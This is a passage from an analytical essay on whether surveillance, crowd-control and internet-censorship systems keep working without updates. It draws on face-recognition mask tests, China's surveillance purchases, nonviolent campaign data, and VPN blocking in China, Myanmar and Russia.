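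Detecting crowds should need little updating. A demonstration has to be visible to have much effect, and ten thousand people in a square look much the same on camera as they did ten years ago. People can gather and disperse before the police arrive, and leave their phones at home. They can smash cameras, but technicians can replace those without an update. The meetings where a few organisers plan a protest are much easier to hide.

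Identification is easier to defeat. Masks, hoods and umbrellas are cheap and hide much of what a face-recognition model relies on, and a whole crowd can start wearing masks overnight. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention Russian activists who painted their faces with patterns meant to confuse the software.

When the police identify more people than they can arrest, identifications can fall without reducing arrests. Suppose that 100,000 people march and the police have enough officers and cells to arrest 2,000. If cameras identify 90 per cent of the marchers, the police choose whom to arrest from 90,000 names. If masks cut the rate to 45 per cent, they choose from 45,000 and still arrest 2,000. Arrests would start to fall only when the rate dropped below 2 per cent, after halving about five and a half times. At a protest of 500 people, by contrast, the police could arrest everyone they identified,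 so halving the identifications would halve the arrests.

The spare margin in identification is therefore widest when the crowd is large. But a large crowd is also hard to frighten, because each of those 100,000 marchers has only a 2 per cent chance of arrest. The organisers whom the police most want are probably also the most careful to cover their faces, and a list of 45,000 names is less useful without theirs.

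Automating punishment removes the limit on how many people a regime can punish. A computer can turn 90,000 health codes red as easily as 2,000. A regime that relied on such punishments would benefit much more from accurate identification, and the number of people it punished would fall in direct proportion to any loss of accuracy. In this respect, full automation makes updates more important.

Ammunition hardly ages, but a machine that fires it also has to steer and to detect and select targets, and crowds can interfere with this in some ways. In November 2019 protesters in Santiago, Chile, pointed dozens of green lasers at a drone, and video appeared to show it losing control and coming down. People can also build barricades, throw paint at a lens or hang nets across a street. How much this interference matters depends on how precise the regime wants to be, and a regime prepared to shoot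 into a crowd, as Iran's was in January 2026, needs hardly any accuracy.

Fear can make up for some lost effectiveness. Let p be a person's estimate of the chance of punishment, c how bad the punishment would be, and b how much taking part is worth to that person. He or she stays at home if:

p · c > b

This person stays home as long as p is at least b / c, so a harsher penalty lets the regime rely on a less effective system. If p falls in proportion to the system's real effectiveness, making the penalty ten times harsher extends the system's useful life by log₂(10), or about 3.3, half-lives. A regime can increase the penalty by decree, without any technical work on the system.

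The formula probably overstates how easily harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being caught. In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Harsh punishment can also anger people who would otherwise have stayed at home, which raises b.

People do not know the real chance of punishment. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor, because they believe they might be under observation. A system that is no longer updated could therefore keep deterring people for years if nobody noticed its decline. But Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect people to lose their fear once they see the system make mistakes. Deterrence may therefore last longer than the system's accuracy but disappear much faster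 than the accuracy did.

### Masks as a test of frozen software

The pandemic came close to being an experiment on how face recognition performs without updates. Billions of people covered their faces within a few months, and NIST, the American standards institute, already had algorithms that companies and universities had submitted before anyone expected mass masking. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 of them on 6.2 million photographs of a million people. Each algorithm had to decide whether a traveller's border-crossing photograph showed the same person as an earlier application photograph. The researchers digitally added masks to the border photographs and set each algorithm to wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 100,000.

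In November 2020, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka repeated the test with 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March (*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*). The older algorithms can represent frozen systems and the newer ones updated systems.

| Share of genuine matches missed | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted after mid-March 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best algorithms, no mask | 0.3% | 0.3% |
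| Best algorithms, largest mask | about 5% | about 5% |
| Some algorithms that missed under 1% without masks | 20–50% | 10–40% |
| Increase for the median algorithm, largest mask | 36 times | 30 times |

With masked faces, a police force using one of the best old algorithms would have seen its success rate fall from 99.7 to about 95 per cent, and updating would have helped little. A force with one of the weaker algorithms might have lost half its matches. It had much more to gain from updating, since some developers cut their error rates to a tenth of their earlier level. The median error rate on masked faces fell by about a quarter. In this test, a force's original choice of algorithm mattered more than whether it had updated since.

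Ngan and colleagues reported that the newer algorithms were about as accurate on masked faces as the best algorithms had been on uncovered faces in mid-2017. NIST described the setback in its 2020 slides as two to three years of lost progress. Security agencies were already buying face recognition in 2017, so that level of accuracy was evidently good enough for some of them.

The test of face recognition with masks was much easier than finding people in a crowd. Travellers look at the camera, and the algorithm compares each of them with one photograph. Police searching a crowd compare every face with a long watchlist, often using images taken from above and in poor light. The masks in the test were plain and left the eyes clear, and nobody wore sunglasses or held an umbrella to avoid recognition. However, the test left out human examiners, who can correct the software's mistakes. The results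 show that good software can still recognise people who use one simple countermeasure, but protesters can combine several.

A different result would matter more to police following an unknown person from one camera to the next. When both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms accepted the wrong person 10 to 100 times as often. At the original setting, comparing one face with 10,000 strangers gives an average of 0.1 false matches. When both faces are masked, that average rises to between one and ten, so the software would often match the face to somebody else in the crowd.

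Face recognition has improved a good deal since 2020. In March 2026 the trade publication Biometric Update reported on a NIST test of more than 350 algorithms. An algorithm from Iris ID, which ranked just above the middle, missed about 1.1 per cent of genuine matches in one category of border photographs while accepting one impostor in a million. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come top in NIST's test of searching large databases, the biggest of which held 12 million identities. In a search using visa and border photographs, it made over 40 per cent fewer errors than the 2025 version. These tests use uncovered faces, so they do not measure how much masks would reduce the accuracy of current software. But a regime that stopped updating its system today would still have much better software than the mask tests used.

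The system would also miss later improvements, but that would not make it recognise fewer people. Faces do age, but NIST's tests include police photographs taken at least 12 years apart, and an official can replace an old photograph by data entry. Unless people deliberately evade the system, little would make it worse except changes in the cameras and computers around it.

### Cameras and unrest in China

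High accuracy is of little use to a regime if it doesn't reduce protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in China. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies had bought from face-recognition firms. One, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

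Simply comparing places with and without the software would be misleading, because local governments buy it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The researchers therefore looked for a cause of unrest that had nothing to do with purchases, and used the weather. From 18 weather measurements, a statistical procedure picked out the combinations that predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They could then ask whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more of the software. In simplified form, they estimated:

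unrest = β₁ · stock + β₂ · weather + β₃ · (weather × stock)

Here "stock" is everything the local security bodies had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" measures how favourable conditions were to unrest. With an average stock, one standard deviation of favourable weather added 0.92 standard deviations of unrest (the estimate of β₂). With a stock one standard deviation larger, it added 0.69, or 25% less, because the estimate of β₃ was −0.23. When the researchers combined purchases of software with purchases of high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell from 0.91 to 0.34.

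Cameras alone had no such effect, nor did face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run local governments. However, the basic estimate for software alone falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, though it becomes significant when the researchers allow for differences in population. A larger combined stock of software and cameras was also associated with more unrest in average weather, probably because earlier unrest had prompted the purchases.

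The finding about cameras counts somewhat against the hypothesis. If the software is what reduced unrest, the system depends on a component that masks can weaken and only engineers can improve. Cameras without software might still help investigate a particular crime, but the study provides no evidence that they reduced unrest.

These systems were also changing. The measure of stock combines old and new purchases, and within two years of its first security contract in a place with above-average unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have. A direct test of the hypothesis would compare prefectures whose software had received no updates for several years with prefectures that had kept theirs current. Beraja and colleagues show that a growing, well-supplied system can reduce unrest by a useful amount, which bears only on the starting level E0 in the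 earlier model.

A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. The software replaced some officers on the street, but people still had to interpret what it found.

### Why unarmed movements win or lose

Unarmed movements have often defeated governments, which would almost never happen if governments were a hundred times as strong. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence, 325 of them mainly nonviolent. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the armed ones. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its aim within a year of its peak.

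Nonviolent campaigns won more than 40 per cent of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, with a high of 65 per cent in the 1990s, but have won less than 34 per cent of the time since. *Nonviolent Action Lab*, from Harvard's Ash Center, looks at a narrower group and estimates that governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010.

The contest function used earlier gives a rough estimate of the government's advantage. The government is about twice as strong as a movement with a 34 per cent chance of success, and nine times as strong as one with a 10 per cent chance. Both ratios are far below a hundred to one. But the data include only campaigns that had already become large, and governments stopped many others before they reached that size. The margin may be wide against a few hundred protesters and narrow against a few hundred thousand.

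Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements rather than to surveillance technology. Campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population at their peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Movements also came to rely more on marches that people could organise quickly online, and less on strikes. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. In the contest function, this drop in participation alone would cut a 65 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent. Everything else, including better repression, would account for the remaining fall to 34 per cent. The calculation is crude, since a movement's strength depends on more than its size.

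Governments have also learned, but mostly in ways that need no engineering. Waging Nonviolence (2017), a publication about protest movements, summarises three of the methods Chenoweth identified: keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening the government's claim to legitimacy. According to the Peace Science Digest, the share of nonviolent campaigns that met with some lethal violence rose from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006 to 92 per cent since 2007, although mass killings became rarer.

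How movements won matters at least as much for automated repression as how often they won. They seldom overpowered the police, and usually won because soldiers, officials or business owners stopped cooperating, as when Serbian security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. A machine force would close off that route for as long as it worked, so a regime whose machines were no longer updated could be safer than these success rates suggest. The rates also don't show how quickly machines would become less effective, because the regimes fell when people refused to use their weapons, not because the weapons were outdated.

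### Opponents who learn

The best historical evidence against the hypothesis comes from the American civil rights movement. In *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, McAdam (1983) used newspaper records to track black protest from 1955 to 1970. Activity rose when the movement introduced a new tactic and fell as segregationists learned to counter it. The movement had little power within political institutions, so it depended on tactics that its opponents did not yet know how to counter.

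The main tactics of the US civil rights movement were the bus boycott, the lunch-counter sit-ins that spread across the South from February 1960, the Freedom Rides of 1961, in which black and white passengers rode interstate buses together, and then citywide campaigns. Students with no special equipment could introduce a new tactic within weeks. If unarmed people can keep introducing new tactics, methods of controlling them may become outdated about as quickly as some weapons do.

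The authorities could adapt just as easily. In Albany, Georgia, police chief Laurie Pritchett studied Martin Luther King's methods before the mass marches of 1961 and 1962. He saw that violence by his officers would help the movement and that King's supporters hoped to fill the jails. He had his officers make arrests calmly and arranged cells in neighbouring counties, so his own jail never filled. King left Albany in August 1962 without ending segregation there. In Birmingham the following spring, the police used dogs and fire hoses on young marchers. The hoses worked as designed, but pictures of them turned much of the country against the city's government.

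In Hong Kong in 2019, both sides adapted within a few months. Protesters against a bill allowing extradition to mainland China hid their faces behind masks and umbrellas and pointed lasers at cameras. They covered tear-gas canisters with traffic cones and poured water inside. Many paid cash for metro tickets to keep their journeys off their travel cards, and in August some sawed down new "smart" lamp posts that they feared would be used to watch them. They avoided fixed leaders and moved on when the police arrived in strength.

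The Hong Kong authorities relied mainly on officers and restrictions. In August 2019 the police admitted sending officers into the crowds dressed as protesters. The railway company closed stations near demonstrations, and in October the government banned masks at protests, which many people ignored. In November the police surrounded the Polytechnic University and arrested or took the names of more than a thousand people who had been inside. Pro-democracy parties still won that month's local elections. The pandemic then interrupted the marches. Chenoweth records that thousands returned to the streets in May 2020, but the national security law that Beijing imposed in June made open protest far more dangerous.

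To regain control, the government needed a police force that could change its methods from one week to the next, because the movement was very different by November from what it had been in June. The government did not need better software, but this supports the hypothesis less than it first seems to.

### What human police do without engineers

Regimes have controlled unarmed populations for decades with batons, gas, rifles and files of names. This is weaker evidence than it seems that repression can go without updates, because the officers using the equipment adapted constantly. A sergeant who sees protesters run down a side street can send men to the other end. If the protesters cover their faces, he can follow a red rucksack. He does not think of these adjustments as system updates, and nobody records them that way.

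Suppose that a force loses effectiveness at a rate λ as the crowd invents new tactics, while its officers restore effectiveness at a rate α by improvising. What a historian sees is the difference:

E(t) = E0 · e^(−(λ − α)t)

If the crowd's new tactics alone would halve the force's effectiveness every year, but officers make up for nine-tenths of the loss, the historian observes a half-life of ten years. If officers make up for all of it, effectiveness never falls, and old equipment seems to work indefinitely. If machines that cannot improvise replace the officers, α drops to zero and the half-life returns to one year, even though neither the crowd nor the equipment has changed. These numbers are invented, but the historian can't tell from long experience with human police whether λ is low, because the crowd's tactics do little damage, or α is high, because officers make up for most of it.

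The table applies this to tactics from Hong Kong and from China's blank-paper protests.

| What the crowd does | What officers can do that day | What a frozen machine force may need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers faces | Follow clothing or make arrests on the spot | A model that can recognise covered faces |
| Points lasers at cameras | Approach from another side | A filter or a different sensor |
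| Splits up and regroups elsewhere | Redirect patrols by radio | Perhaps only a new setting |
| Holds up blank paper | Treat the paper as a slogan | A new detection rule |

Good design can reduce the need for some of these updates. A developer who expects masks can train the model on masked faces before delivery, and one who expects crowds to scatter can give operators a map they can use to redirect the machines. But this gives protesters a reason to try something the developer did not expect. Even crude tactics can be hard to foresee, as the blank paper was.

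General-purpose AI models may narrow the gap further. To make an older image classifier find blank placards, engineers had to collect examples and train it on them. An official can ask a newer model, in ordinary words, to look for people holding blank sheets of paper. Under the definition used here, that is closer to changing a setting than to updating the system. A frozen system built on such a model could therefore respond to some tactics invented after it was finished. It still could not see through a blinded camera or recognise a face that was too well covered.

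Somebody also has to notice that the crowd has changed its tactics and decide what system changes to request. The desk officers Chinese police departments hired after buying face recognition could do this, and there would be far fewer of them than the patrols they replaced. If a regime keeps them, it keeps some of the human improvisation that made old equipment last, but it also keeps a small group of people who could choose not to report what they see.

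## Internet censorship and the tools that evade it

Internet censorship is the strongest case against the hypothesis, because censors and the developers of evasion tools may have to adapt about as often as armies do. The people using these tools are unarmed and mostly know little about networks, but they don't have to work out their own methods, as protesters facing a police line do. They can download an app whose developers have studied the filter and release a new version when it changes.

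Some parts of national firewalls have nevertheless worked for two decades with little change. How quickly a part becomes outdated depends on what it has to detect.

### How a national firewall works

A national firewall is a set of machines that inspect internet traffic on a country's networks and disrupt connections the government doesn't want. The best known is China's Great Firewall. Wu (2025), in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, explains that the name covers several censorship systems, with separate teams for development, operations, hardware and management.

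The oldest method interferes with address lookups. Before a phone can open a website, it sends a query to a directory service called the Domain Name System (DNS) to get the site's numerical address. Machines at China's network border monitor these queries and reply with a wrong address when a query names a banned site. The query and the true answer still get through (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, *Wallbleed*, 2025), but the false answer arrives first because the machine is closer, and the phone accepts the first answer it receives. The user then sees an error.

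Someone who gets the right address some other way still has to connect to the site. Most web traffic is encrypted, but the first message of an encrypted connection usually includes the site's name in plain text, because one server may host many sites. A filter can read the name and break the connection. Engineers have since designed ways to encrypt the name too, and Fan and colleagues mention a separate Chinese filter that targets an early version of this encryption.

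A VPN gets around both methods. It sends everything through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, called a proxy, which fetches the website for the user. The firewall can detect only a connection to an unfamiliar computer, so the censor has to recognise the VPN traffic itself. Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, describe how China does this. An automated system checks traffic for telltale features, such as data that look too random to be ordinary traffic. Sometimes it blocks the server on that evidence alone. In other cases it first sends the server a connection that imitates a circumvention tool, then uses the response to decide whether to block it. These test connections come from so many changing addresses that a proxy cannot refuse them all.

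Censorship methods need different amounts of engineering. An official can add a newly banned newspaper to a list of blocked site names without changing the software, and the block will work as long as devices look up and announce names in the same way. A rule for recognising VPN traffic is less durable because it relies on what a tool's traffic looks like, which the developers can change in their next release.

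### A filter that leaked its own memory

China's address-lookup filter kept censoring for at least two years despite a serious flaw. Fan and colleagues began measuring the flaw in October 2021. The flaw affected one of at least three kinds of machine that the filter uses to send false answers.

A lookup divides a site's name into pieces and gives the length of each piece before it. The machine did not check these lengths. If a query listed a three-letter piece as 32 bytes long, the machine read past the end of the query and copied 29 bytes of its own memory into the false answer. A single answer could leak up to 125 bytes. Over two years the researchers collected 5.1 billion answers, some of which contained fragments of other people's traffic, including what appeared to be passwords.

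The operators began installing a patch in September 2023 and finished on 1 November, but it missed one way of triggering the flaw, which they fixed on 28 March 2024. The developers had some warning, since a similar flaw in the firewall had been published as early as 2010. The firewall kept blocking throughout, because every leaked fragment arrived inside a false answer about a banned site.

This is weaker evidence for slow ageing than it may seem. The flaw exposed the firewall's memory but did not help anyone reach a blocked site, so the operators could ignore it without losing control of what people read. The format of the leaked data also changed in September 2022 and again in June 2023, probably because engineers had altered the machines.

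The filter's longer history is more persuasive. Two groups of researchers documented China's false answers in 2002, and the filter still uses this method. Studies in 2007 and 2020, and Fan and colleagues in 2023, found that the filter monitored only the standard channel for lookups, so lookups sent through another channel have escaped it for about 16 years.

The filter has survived with this gap because most people never change how their devices look up addresses. Russia has a similar weakness. In February 2026 the authorities removed YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and other services from a national directory, but users could get around this by changing a setting, according to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026). Such a filter has a very low decay rate, but it was never much use against determined people, so they had little reason to develop new ways around it. To stop them as well, a censor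 has to recognise their tools.

### Myanmar's firewall and its support contract

In September 2025 a leak of roughly 600 gigabytes of files revealed how a government buys that ability. The files came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells firewalls, and from a state research laboratory that works with it. Geedge's co-founder, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall. Geedge's foreign customers include Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan. In Pakistan, its equipment replaced that of the Canadian company Sandvine. China also uses Geedge's main product as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems, according to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

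Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that Geedge, which supplied the military junta, tested its system in Myanmar between June and November 2022. By 2024 the equipment was in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecommunications companies, and Geedge had given the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including popular VPNs and the messaging app Signal.

The software came with "long-term authorization", so the junta could presumably keep running it after the support ended. But Geedge also offered a free three-year warranty, with monthly system updates and technicians sent to Myanmar. After that, it expected the ministry in charge to buy a further support package, which included two on-site engineers.

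Monthly updates are evidence against the idea that a system for controlling citizens can run for years without engineers. But a warranty shows what a company was willing to supply, not how much worse the firewall would have worked without the updates. Software companies like to sell support, and some updates may only have fixed faults.

The files suggest that evasion created much of the work. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) found server lists for the commercial service NordVPN and addresses used by Psiphon, a free circumvention tool. They also describe a Geedge program for taking VPN apps apart to learn which servers they use and what their traffic looks like. One set of documents listed nine commercial VPNs as "resolved", according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025).

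Geedge and its customers divide this work. Tong and Cai (2025) report in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* that local staff can choose which tools to block or allow, while Geedge updates the inspection system remotely from China. The company also pools the proxy servers it finds in all its customers' countries, so a server found in Pakistan can go onto Myanmar's blocklist almost immediately. Without Geedge, Myanmar's junta could still edit its lists, but it would get no new detection rules and would not learn of most newly found servers.

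Keith McManamen, an analyst at Psiphon, told The Globe and Mail that internet providers used to buy ready-made censorship software, put in a simple list of banned sites and leave it alone. Governments now pay vendors whose teams install the system and keep adding capabilities. They would have less reason to pay for this if the old lists were still good enough.

OONI's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* (2022) found that people in Myanmar could still reach Psiphon, a specialised circumvention tool, on local networks that year. Geedge developed a tool to detect the servers that Psiphon connected to, and access was highly limited from June 2024 to March 2025. A well-supported firewall therefore restricted Psiphon for about nine months, longer than most of the cycles in Ukraine's drone war.

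Yet McManamen said that Psiphon gained users during the worst of the disruption, because the firewall was disrupting other tools as much or more. People who lost one tool evidently tried another. Human Rights Myanmar describes users regularly installing new VPNs as the censors blocked each one that became popular. The junta's infrastructure stopped 79 per cent of direct attempts to reach the largest independent news sites, so it worked fairly well against people without a VPN. VPN users had to pay for expensive mobile data and risk punishment.

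Geedge's work in one country did not always lead to a block in another. Its documents mention efforts to block Psiphon in Ethiopia, but The Globe and Mail found that the block apparently never happened, despite the tests in Myanmar.

### Russia's campaign against VPNs

Russia first tried to stop circumvention mainly with laws and blocklists. A law that took effect in November 2017 required VPN providers to block banned sites. In 2018 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram by blacklisting its IP addresses. Telegram kept moving to new addresses, so the regulator blocked millions belonging to large cloud companies such as Amazon before giving up.

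From 2019 the government put filtering machines controlled by Roskomnadzor on every internet provider's network. These machines can identify traffic by type as well as destination, and slow it by any chosen amount. But when the government extended its campaign against VPNs in 2023, it relied on banning particular services and pressing app stores to remove them. CEPA reports that users moved to services that were still available. After 2024 Roskomnadzor began blocking the protocols that VPNs use to send data, including some that disguise the traffic.

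This sequence comes close to testing what officials can do without engineers. Banning another service is largely data entry, and Russia could in principle have kept doing it without updating its system. But after users showed that they could switch services faster than officials could add them to the list, Russia switched to recognising protocols, which requires new detection rules.

Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* (2026). The agency had also been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols since December 2025. When reports spread in late 2025 that it had blocked VLESS, an advanced circumvention protocol, most VPN providers sent their users new configurations, Mediazona found.

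Other developers changed the protocol itself. AmneziaWG is a modified version of WireGuard, a fast VPN protocol that filters can easily recognise from the shape of its data packets. The first AmneziaWG, released in 2024, disguised that shape. Its developer, Amnezia, later concluded that this was not always enough because filters could also use statistics and patterns of behaviour, so version 2.0 imitated other kinds of traffic. The authorities then targeted Amnezia's servers using a combination of features, including packet size, and the company changed the profile of the whole connection in response, according to TechRadar's *Amnezia VPN improves anti-censorship protocol as Russia escalates anti-VPN regime*. Amnezia has since released version 3.1, which it says is better at evading AI-based traffic analysis.

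Russia increased its pressure on VPN services again in 2026. Ten services reported tighter restrictions in the week after September's parliamentary elections, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). One had to replace eight servers in five days, and two others found that Roskomnadzor had blocked all of their servers' addresses. Alexey Kozlyuk, who chairs an association of VPN providers, said pressure had been growing since early August, though some services had noticed no increase.

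Neither replacing a circumvention tool's server nor adding the new server's address to a blocklist requires new code. A firewall whose software was no longer updated could therefore keep blocking new servers as long as its old detection rules still found them. Once the tool's traffic changed enough to evade those rules, officials would have to find the servers another way, such as by installing the app and seeing where it connected.

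Russia's firewall also needs more capacity over time, even when nobody is attacking it, because people use more data every year. A source in the telecoms market told the newspaper Kommersant that the filtering machines could not always handle the traffic, so blocked sites sometimes became reachable. The government planned to increase capacity two and a half times by 2030. Its budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). Buying more machines of the same design would not count as an update, but it would still take money and technicians.

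This effort did not prevent a large rise in VPN use. The share of Russians who said they used a VPN rose from 23 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2026, according to 112.ua's *A VPN Surge in Russia*, and OSW puts the current share at 40 per cent or more. People may hesitate to admit to using a VPN, so the survey figures could be too low. Downloads rose much faster. Google Play downloads in March 2026 were 14 times those of March 2025, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). One person can download several apps as each stops working, so some of that increase may reflect successful blocking.

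How well Russia's filtering of Telegram worked depends on whether it is judged by failed connections or by how many people it kept off the app. In the first ten days of April 2026, people in Russia without a VPN could reach Telegram only 5 per cent of the time, according to OSW. But its audience had fallen by only about 1.5 per cent in the first quarter, as restrictions tightened, and still exceeded 94 million.

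### How the pace compares with war

The intervals between changes in these contests are similar to those in Ukraine. AmneziaWG's main software package advanced 15 version numbers in about 25 and a half months, from 0.2.2 in February 2024 (Amnezia, 2024) to 0.2.17 at the end of March 2026 (Amnezia, 2026).

| Contest | What changes | Typical interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drones in Ukraine | One side answers the other's latest change | 2 weeks to 3 months |
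| Russia's Geran drone in 2025 | Design of the anti-jamming antenna | About 3 months |
| Myanmar's firewall | System updates under Geedge's warranty | 1 month |
| AmneziaWG | Numbered software releases | 1.7 months |

The table probably overstates the pace of updating in censorship a little, because some AmneziaWG releases will have fixed ordinary bugs. Larger redesigns were less frequent. The protocol went from its first version to 3.1 in under three years, averaging up to a year and a half between main versions, while front-line drones entered a new phase of development about every six months.

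As with the drone cycles, these intervals do not give a decay rate. Nobody seems to have published one for a national firewall, since censors usually keep updating theirs.

The closest figure concerns a circumvention tool. Lantern had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the beginning of 2023 and fewer than 500,000 two years later, according to Batke and Edelson. That is a fall of at least seven-eighths, or three halvings, so:

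half-life ≤ 24 months / 3 = 8 months

Lantern was losing users while China's censors kept working against it. Some users may have moved to other tools, so people may not have been losing access to foreign sites as fast as the eight-month half-life implies. Still, the decline suggests that well-staffed censors can wear down a popular tool in months. If developers can wear down an unattended filter as quickly, the first premise, that domestic systems lose effectiveness more slowly, is wrong for the part of the firewall that recognises VPNs.

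Developers can copy their work for almost nothing, which gives them a large advantage. A better drone helps an army only after factories have made thousands and crews have learned to fly them. But a few programmers can write a new way to disguise internet traffic, and millions of people can install it without understanding how it works. Russia's five most popular VPN apps together had 7.3 million active users at the end of 2025. Many developers also live abroad, where the regime can't easily arrest them. However, free tools such as Psiphon and Tor depend heavily on grants, and much of that money comes from the United States.

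Censors have some of the same advantages. Geedge's shared database and central updates let a small group of engineers serve several governments. Popularity can also harm a circumvention tool by attracting the censors' attention. One provider told researchers that a service in China tends to come under attack once it becomes widely known. Chinese users often turn instead to small black-market services, which sellers call "airports" and which cost about $2 to $26 a month.

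The Geedge leak could give developers of evasion tools an advantage for a while. Ablove, Walker and colleagues used the leaked source code to build and run their own copy of the company's firewall, and learned which protocols it can read and how it writes its blocking rules. Developers with a working copy can test a new way of disguising traffic before releasing it. Geedge can change its product in response, but a government that didn't update would still be running the version its opponents had studied.

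### When stopping most people is enough

A regime may not mind if a few people get through. Its aim may be to keep most of the population away from foreign news and uncensored discussion, and the slow-ageing parts of a firewall can do that without recognising any VPNs. Suppose that v is the share of internet users who try to use a VPN, and f is the share of those attempts that the firewall stops. If the firewall stops everyone else, the share of users who get through is:

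leakage = v · (1 − f)

When the regime stops updating its firewall, f falls as developers change their tools. If f reaches zero, everyone who tries to use a VPN succeeds and leakage equals v.

In two hypothetical countries, the firewall stops 80 per cent of VPN attempts and the regime can tolerate leakage of 10 per cent, meaning that one person in ten gets through. In the first country, only 5 per cent of people try to use a VPN. Leakage starts at 1 per cent and cannot exceed 5 per cent even if the firewall stops nobody, so the regime could dismiss its VPN specialists permanently. In the second, 40 per cent try. Leakage starts at 8 per cent and reaches 10 per cent once the firewall's success rate falls to 75 per cent. If that rate halves every two months without updates, leakage reaches the regime's limit in less than a week.

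China looks more like the first country. Estimates from 2015 and 2018 suggested that about 30 per cent of its internet users had circumvention tools, while one from 2022 put the share near 3 per cent. Batke and Edelson warn that such estimates often rest on small samples or unexplained methods, but they think the share probably did fall a lot. They attribute the fall to the crackdown that began in 2017 and to Chinese apps that do most of what people want. One user told researchers that his or her parents had little interest in a family chat on Signal because they did everything else on WeChat. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of Chinese internet users did not know that sites such as Google were unavailable.

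Lack of interest can do more than the filter to keep people from censored news. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a VPN. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news, but those who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended.

A regime can also reduce v without new detection rules. Russia has banned advertising for VPNs, and Apple has removed many VPN apps from its Russian store at the regulator's request. Mobile operators stopped letting customers top up their Apple accounts from their phone balances, a common way to pay for a VPN. Mediazona judged that such institutional and commercial pressure had done more than the technical measures.

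Governments can defeat a circumvention technique by putting pressure on companies. In the 2010s, some tools hid their traffic behind the names of large cloud services that governments did not want to block. Google and Amazon stopped allowing this in 2018, and some observers attribute the change to Russian pressure. Because the companies made the change themselves, censors did not have to find a technical way to block the tools.

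But Russia has also asked companies to do more technical work. In spring 2026 the digital ministry told more than 20 internet companies, including banks and online shops, to refuse customers using a VPN, and sent out a manual on detecting VPNs. Mediazona expected VPN developers to get around these checks quickly. Experts told Kommersant that when platforms restrict VPN traffic, people use the platforms less rather than giving up their VPNs. A policy meant to spread the burden of censorship therefore needs engineers at many firms to cooperate, and costs those firms business.

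In Russia, v is already high, partly because the regime blocked services people were used to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the government itself introduced Russians to VPNs, and that Roskomnadzor is now fighting the internet habits of tens of millions of people. Russia would find it hard to copy China's approach quickly, because Russians would first have to find the domestic replacements good enough. The state is promoting its own messenger, Max, but even officials reportedly bought separate phones to avoid installing it on their personal ones.

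Even a low v may not protect China permanently. If its firewall stopped recognising VPNs, they would become easier to use and recommend, and the share of people trying them might rise back towards the earlier 30 per cent. That would probably take years, because people would have to hear about VPNs and want what they offer. A firewall that was no longer updated could fail to stop determined users within months but still block most people for much longer.

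Those determined users may include the people a regime fears most. Most Chinese VPN users are probably not dissidents, and in one 2018 industry analysis 54 per cent wanted better entertainment. But 3 per cent of internet users is a large group compared with the average mass movement since 2010, which drew 1.3 per cent of the population at its peak. A few organisers with access to the outside could also pass news on by word of mouth.

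In a crisis, v can rise in days. If a regime blocks a popular app during a protest, people who had never wanted a VPN have a reason to install one, and they will choose whichever still works. A regime with an outdated filter could block everything except a list of approved services, as Russia already does during mobile shutdowns, but that would also disrupt its supporters' lives.

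## What happened when suppliers cut regimes off

Censors rarely choose to stop updating a firewall, but foreign suppliers have sometimes ended the updates by leaving the country. Their equipment usually stays behind, so these withdrawals come close to experiments in how a system performs without updates. The best-documented withdrawal involves a tool for breaking into phones.

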